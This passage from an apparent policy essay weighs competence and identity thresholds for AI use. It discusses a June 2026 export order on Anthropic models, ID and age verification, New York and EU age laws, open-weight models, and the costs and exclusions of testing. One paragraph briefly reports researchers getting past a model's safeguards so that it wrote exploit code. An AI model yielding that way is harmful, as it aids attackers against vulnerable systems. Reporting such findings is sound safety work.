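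Crash records can't show how many people the licence requirement keeps off the road, because those people don't crash. But the figures do suggest that many of the most dangerous drivers drive without a licence.

A threshold for AI would need its own versions of the tools that enforce driving licences.

| In driving | Nearest equivalent in AI | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number plate | An account, an API key or an identifier for each agent | People steal, share and sell them |
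| Police stop | The AI company checks permission at login and monitors requests | Nobody checks a model on a private computer |
| Central licence record | A list of licensed and banned users that all AI companies consult | A banned user returns under a new identity; the list itself becomes a target for thieves |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurance or a deposit for people who run agents | Insurers have few records of accidents from which to set a price |

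A company that hosts a model can check permission before every request, while police can stop only a small sample of cars. This could make enforcement much stronger than it is on the roads. But the company has to know the relevant fact about the user, and in June 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to act on a fact about its users that the company did not know.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the ban applied to foreigners inside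 the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". American citizens lost access too, though the order did not mention them. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

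Asking users for identification would not have solved the problem quickly. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that in most states a driving licence doesn't record citizenship, and that foreigners living in the country on a visa can get one. Passports would have worked for individuals, but much AI use doesn't involve a person logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warns that requests also arrive through companies' internal tools, autonomous agents and any software that passes text to the model. A sales program might have switched to Fable 5 automatically when it came out, without its users knowing. Anthropic could see which company was paying, but not which employee typed a question or what passport that employee held.

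The government acted because Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that routinely recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

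Outside opinion was mostly hostile to the order. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would deny its best models to the British. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic, which had spent months advertising how dangerous its model was. He argued that a company that keeps calling its product a weapon should expect officials to believe it.

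The government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic announced the approval the next day, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it became unavailable.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about serious ways round its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. None of these terms requires the company to check anyone's nationality. The government had begun with a rule about users but settled for changes to the product and closer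 supervision of the company.

The order may have achieved little even while it was in force. Anthropic tested several other models and found that all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a foreigner cut off from Fable 5 could have got the same code from Moonshot's model.

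The episode is better evidence against a sudden threshold than against every threshold. A licensing law could give companies a year to start collecting licence numbers when people sign up, and a licence number is easier to check than a nationality. The law would still have to specify who needs a licence when software sends requests on behalf of many people, whether everyone who uses it or only the person who sets it up. For agents, RealistSec's plan requires a licence only for the person who sets them up, which is easier to enforce.

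### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

A strict threshold would probably need identity checks as well as a competence test, because otherwise one person could take the test for another. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began checking the identities of some users of ordinary accounts, separately from their trusted-access schemes.

In January, OpenAI announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals, including the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account. Users it classifies as under 18 keep their accounts but get a version with less violent, sexual and otherwise sensitive material. An adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age to Persona, the verification firm that also serves Daybreak, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending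 on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only the person's date of birth or estimated age.

Mistakes are likely to be common. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's earlier, similar system wrongly flagged a great many adults. The consequences of an error are mild for a ChatGPT user. If a company used the same kind of guess to decide who was competent enough to run an agent, the consequences would be much more serious, and the user could not correct the error with a photograph.

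Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain features or as part of routine checks. They need a physical, government-issued photo ID and a phone with a camera, because they may also be asked for a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, keeps the images on its own systems, but Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the data or share it for marketing. Users who repeatedly fail verification can write to Anthropic.

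The objections have focused on Persona. The firm turns the selfie into a template of facial geometry and compares it with the document, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Founders Fund, the venture firm led by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Gizmodo reports that researchers found Persona checking people's biometric data against government watchlists, and that the chat platform Discord then abandoned its plan to use the firm. Some users suspected that Anthropic's checks were a way to enforce the June order. An Anthropic engineer denied this and said the checks applied to only a small subset of users. Anthropic had announced its work with Persona in April, two months before the order, which supports the denial.

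A deeper objection is that both ways of checking users invade their privacy. Document checks create a store of faces and passports that would attract thieves. Age prediction avoids that for most people, but it does so by inferring their age from what they discuss with the chatbot, and anyone who wants OpenAI to stop predicting has to be checked by Persona instead. A competence test could avoid some of this by attaching the pass to an account rather than a named person, with a security key to make the account harder to steal. Someone could still pass and then sell the account and key together, but that may be an acceptable risk if the aim is to prevent accidents.

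### Age limits

Age is the simplest threshold to write into law, because it depends on a single fact and needs no syllabus. New York has passed such a law for chatbots, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reported in October 2026 that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not ban minors from chatbots, but it lets companies offer twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature only to users they have determined are not minors. These include sexual material and encouragement of self-harm, but also flattery, personal opinions and references to personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session. The law covers almost any system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language. It exempts a business's internal tools, as well as customer-service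 bots and technical or research assistants that can't discuss anything else.

Adults will therefore have to prove their age to get features that most chatbots now have, and those who refuse will get the version for minors. A company may take a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the data from the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

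The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would "effectively ban minors from accessing increasingly essential online and technological tools", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That could happen if companies found it cheaper to refuse minors than to build a second version for them. Anthropic already closes the accounts of people it believes are under 18. The law also assumes that a company can build a chatbot that doesn't flatter people, which *The Competence Gate* expected no company to do voluntarily. If companies build one for minors, adults may reasonably ask for it too.

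The European Commission wants to go further. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026 aims to protect minors from "risky digital services and AI systems". A draft leaked three days earlier would have restricted under-15s' access to chatbots, social media, video platforms and online games, according to Reuters' *EU is set to propose ban on social media and AI chatbots* (2026).

The Commission then presented a more gradual scheme. McNeil and Chan (2026), in *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13*, describe a ban for children under 13, limited "mini accounts" supervised by a guardian from 13 to 15, and a duty on platforms to provide a safe design for users from 15 to 18. Reports differ on whether the ban covers chatbots. ABC News' *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (2026) includes them, while LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils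 EU KIDS Act*, mentions only social media accounts. Platforms would have to keep chatbots out of teenagers' accounts by default, according to n-tv's *EU-Kommission will KI-Chatbots aus Jugend-Accounts aussperren* (2026).

The member states still have to debate and vote on the plan, which could take years. In October 2025, a European Parliament committee had already asked for a higher age limit of 16 for using social media and AI companions without a parent's consent, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

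The proposal resembles graduated licensing and has attracted a similar criticism. Simeon de Brouwer of the digital-rights group EDRi said it "merely delays" young people's exposure to harm, because platforms will target them as soon as they pass the threshold. American states saw a similar pattern with driving, where graduated licensing was associated with fewer fatal crashes at 16 but more at 18. The mini accounts could help if teenagers learn something from using them, which they would not from a plain ban followed by full access.

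These laws don't test competence, but they matter for a competence threshold because once companies can reliably mark an account as an adult's, adding a second mark for passing a test would be technically easy. Supporters of licensing will see this as useful groundwork, while the privacy campaigners will see it as the reason to resist marking adult accounts at all.

### Models that anyone can download

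Every check described so far needs a company between the user and the model. New York's law binds whoever "provides" a chatbot to a user, but a 15-year-old who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home has no provider to ask their age.

Open-weight models are also no longer weak. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from its training to make it less useful to criminals. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only a small part of the gain, probably because breaking a program takes much of the same skill as writing one. Anyone has been able to download the model since 4 November, and users can train it further on whatever they like, including the material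 Moonshot removed.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December. If a licence became compulsory, a person who failed the test could still use this model, and so could a criminal who never took it, because a government can't recall downloaded copies and the developer is in China.

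Supporters of a threshold reply that a partial barrier still delays and deters people. The strongest models are still available only as hosted services, so anyone who uses an open-weight model instead gives up some capability. The largest open-weight models also need costly hardware, so most people who want one will use a copy hosted by a company, and a government can require that company to check its customers. The rules Egan and Heim propose for firms that rent out computing power could cover some of those who run their own copy. RealistSec estimates that most autonomous agents also depend on a few large providers, though that may change if open-weight models keep improving.

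A threshold prevents less harm when the people it is meant to stop can use a downloaded model instead. In the previous section's vetting example, an intent check stops 4,000 malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 9,950 honest ones, or about 2.5 honest people for each malicious one. If half of the 4,000 can do the same harm with a downloaded model, the check stops only 2,000 and the ratio doubles to about 5. If a share *e* of the rejected malicious applicants have an equally good alternative, the ratio is multiplied by 1/(1 − *e*), so at 90% it is ten times as high. The check is therefore most useful for abilities that only hosted models have, and it becomes less useful as downloadable models catch up.

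The gap matters less if the aim is to prevent accidents, because careless users have no particular wish to escape supervision and will mostly choose whatever is easiest. But that holds only while taking the test is less trouble than switching. A long or irritating test would push some of them towards models with weaker safeguards and nobody watching for misuse, where they would be less safe than on a hosted service without a test. This is reason enough to keep the course short, as the LessWrong proposal recommends.

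### The cost in hours

Even a short course would be expensive if a billion people had to take it. The five to twelve hours proposed in the LessWrong plan would add up to five to twelve billion hours, or a year's work for 2.5 to 6 million full-time workers at about 2,000 hours each. If people's time is worth $10 an hour on average, the course would cost $50 to $120 per person and $50 billion to $120 billion in total, not counting examiners or identity checks.

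Whether that is too much depends on how much harm the course prevents. Suppose one user in 1,000 causes serious harm by mistake each year, and the course cuts this by 10% for five years, after which its contents are out of date. It would then prevent one serious accident for every 2,000 people who take it, and the time they spend would be worth $100,000 to $240,000 in total. A user who deletes a company's only copy of its accounts might do that much damage, but one who believes an invented fact usually won't. All these numbers are assumptions, and the 10% is generous by the standards of driver education.

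Requiring renewal would multiply the time people spend on the course. A three-year licence would take up 1.7 to 4 billion hours every year, but a permanent one would soon certify knowledge of models that nobody uses. Limiting who must take the course would save far more time than shortening it. If only the million people who want dangerous capabilities had to take it, the twelve-hour version would require 12 million hours, a thousandth of the time needed to train everyone.

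### Who would be left out

A test can be a serious obstacle for some people, even if averages don't show it. Price and convenience strongly affect who gets a driving licence. Fewer Louisiana teenagers got one at 15 after the state required a long, expensive course, and fewer in Connecticut did after their high schools dropped driving lessons. Many of these teenagers could wait until they were older, but an adult who needs AI for work might not be able to.

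The test fee itself rarely stops people. In 2025 a British learner paid £23 for the theory test and £62 for a weekday practical test. Preparation cost more, since learners take about 45 hours of professional lessons on average, which cost well over £1,000 in total. An online AI course could be free, but a person with a tutor or a patient colleague would still be more likely to pass than one studying alone after a shift. Age may also matter. Teenagers pass the British practical test more often than middle-aged candidates, and older people with little experience of chatbots might find an AI test even harder.

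Identity checks would exclude people who could pass a competence exam but have no official ID. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people worldwide had no official proof of identity, around half of them children. In the United States, researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that about 21 million adult citizens had no current driving licence, and that 2.6 million had no current government photo ID.

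Having a document may not be enough either. Anthropic does not accept expired or damaged IDs, temporary paper IDs or the digital driving licences that some states issue, and a user without a phone camera can't take the selfie. These rules make fraud harder, but they fall most heavily on people who have recently moved, lost their papers or can't afford to replace them.

Some of these people have the most to gain from AI. People who represent themselves account for most of the American court cases over citations invented by AI, so a supporter of testing could argue that they most need a test. But many of them use a chatbot because they can't pay a lawyer, and failing a test would leave them without either.

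A government could shut out fewer people by paying for the course, offering it in public libraries and letting library staff confirm the identity of people without passports. It could give slow readers extra time and let people who have not passed work under the supervision of someone who has, as learner drivers do. RealistSec's plan already includes such supervision for junior developers. The most effective measure would be to leave ordinary questions open to everyone and apply the threshold only to agents that can spend money, delete files or attack other people's systems.
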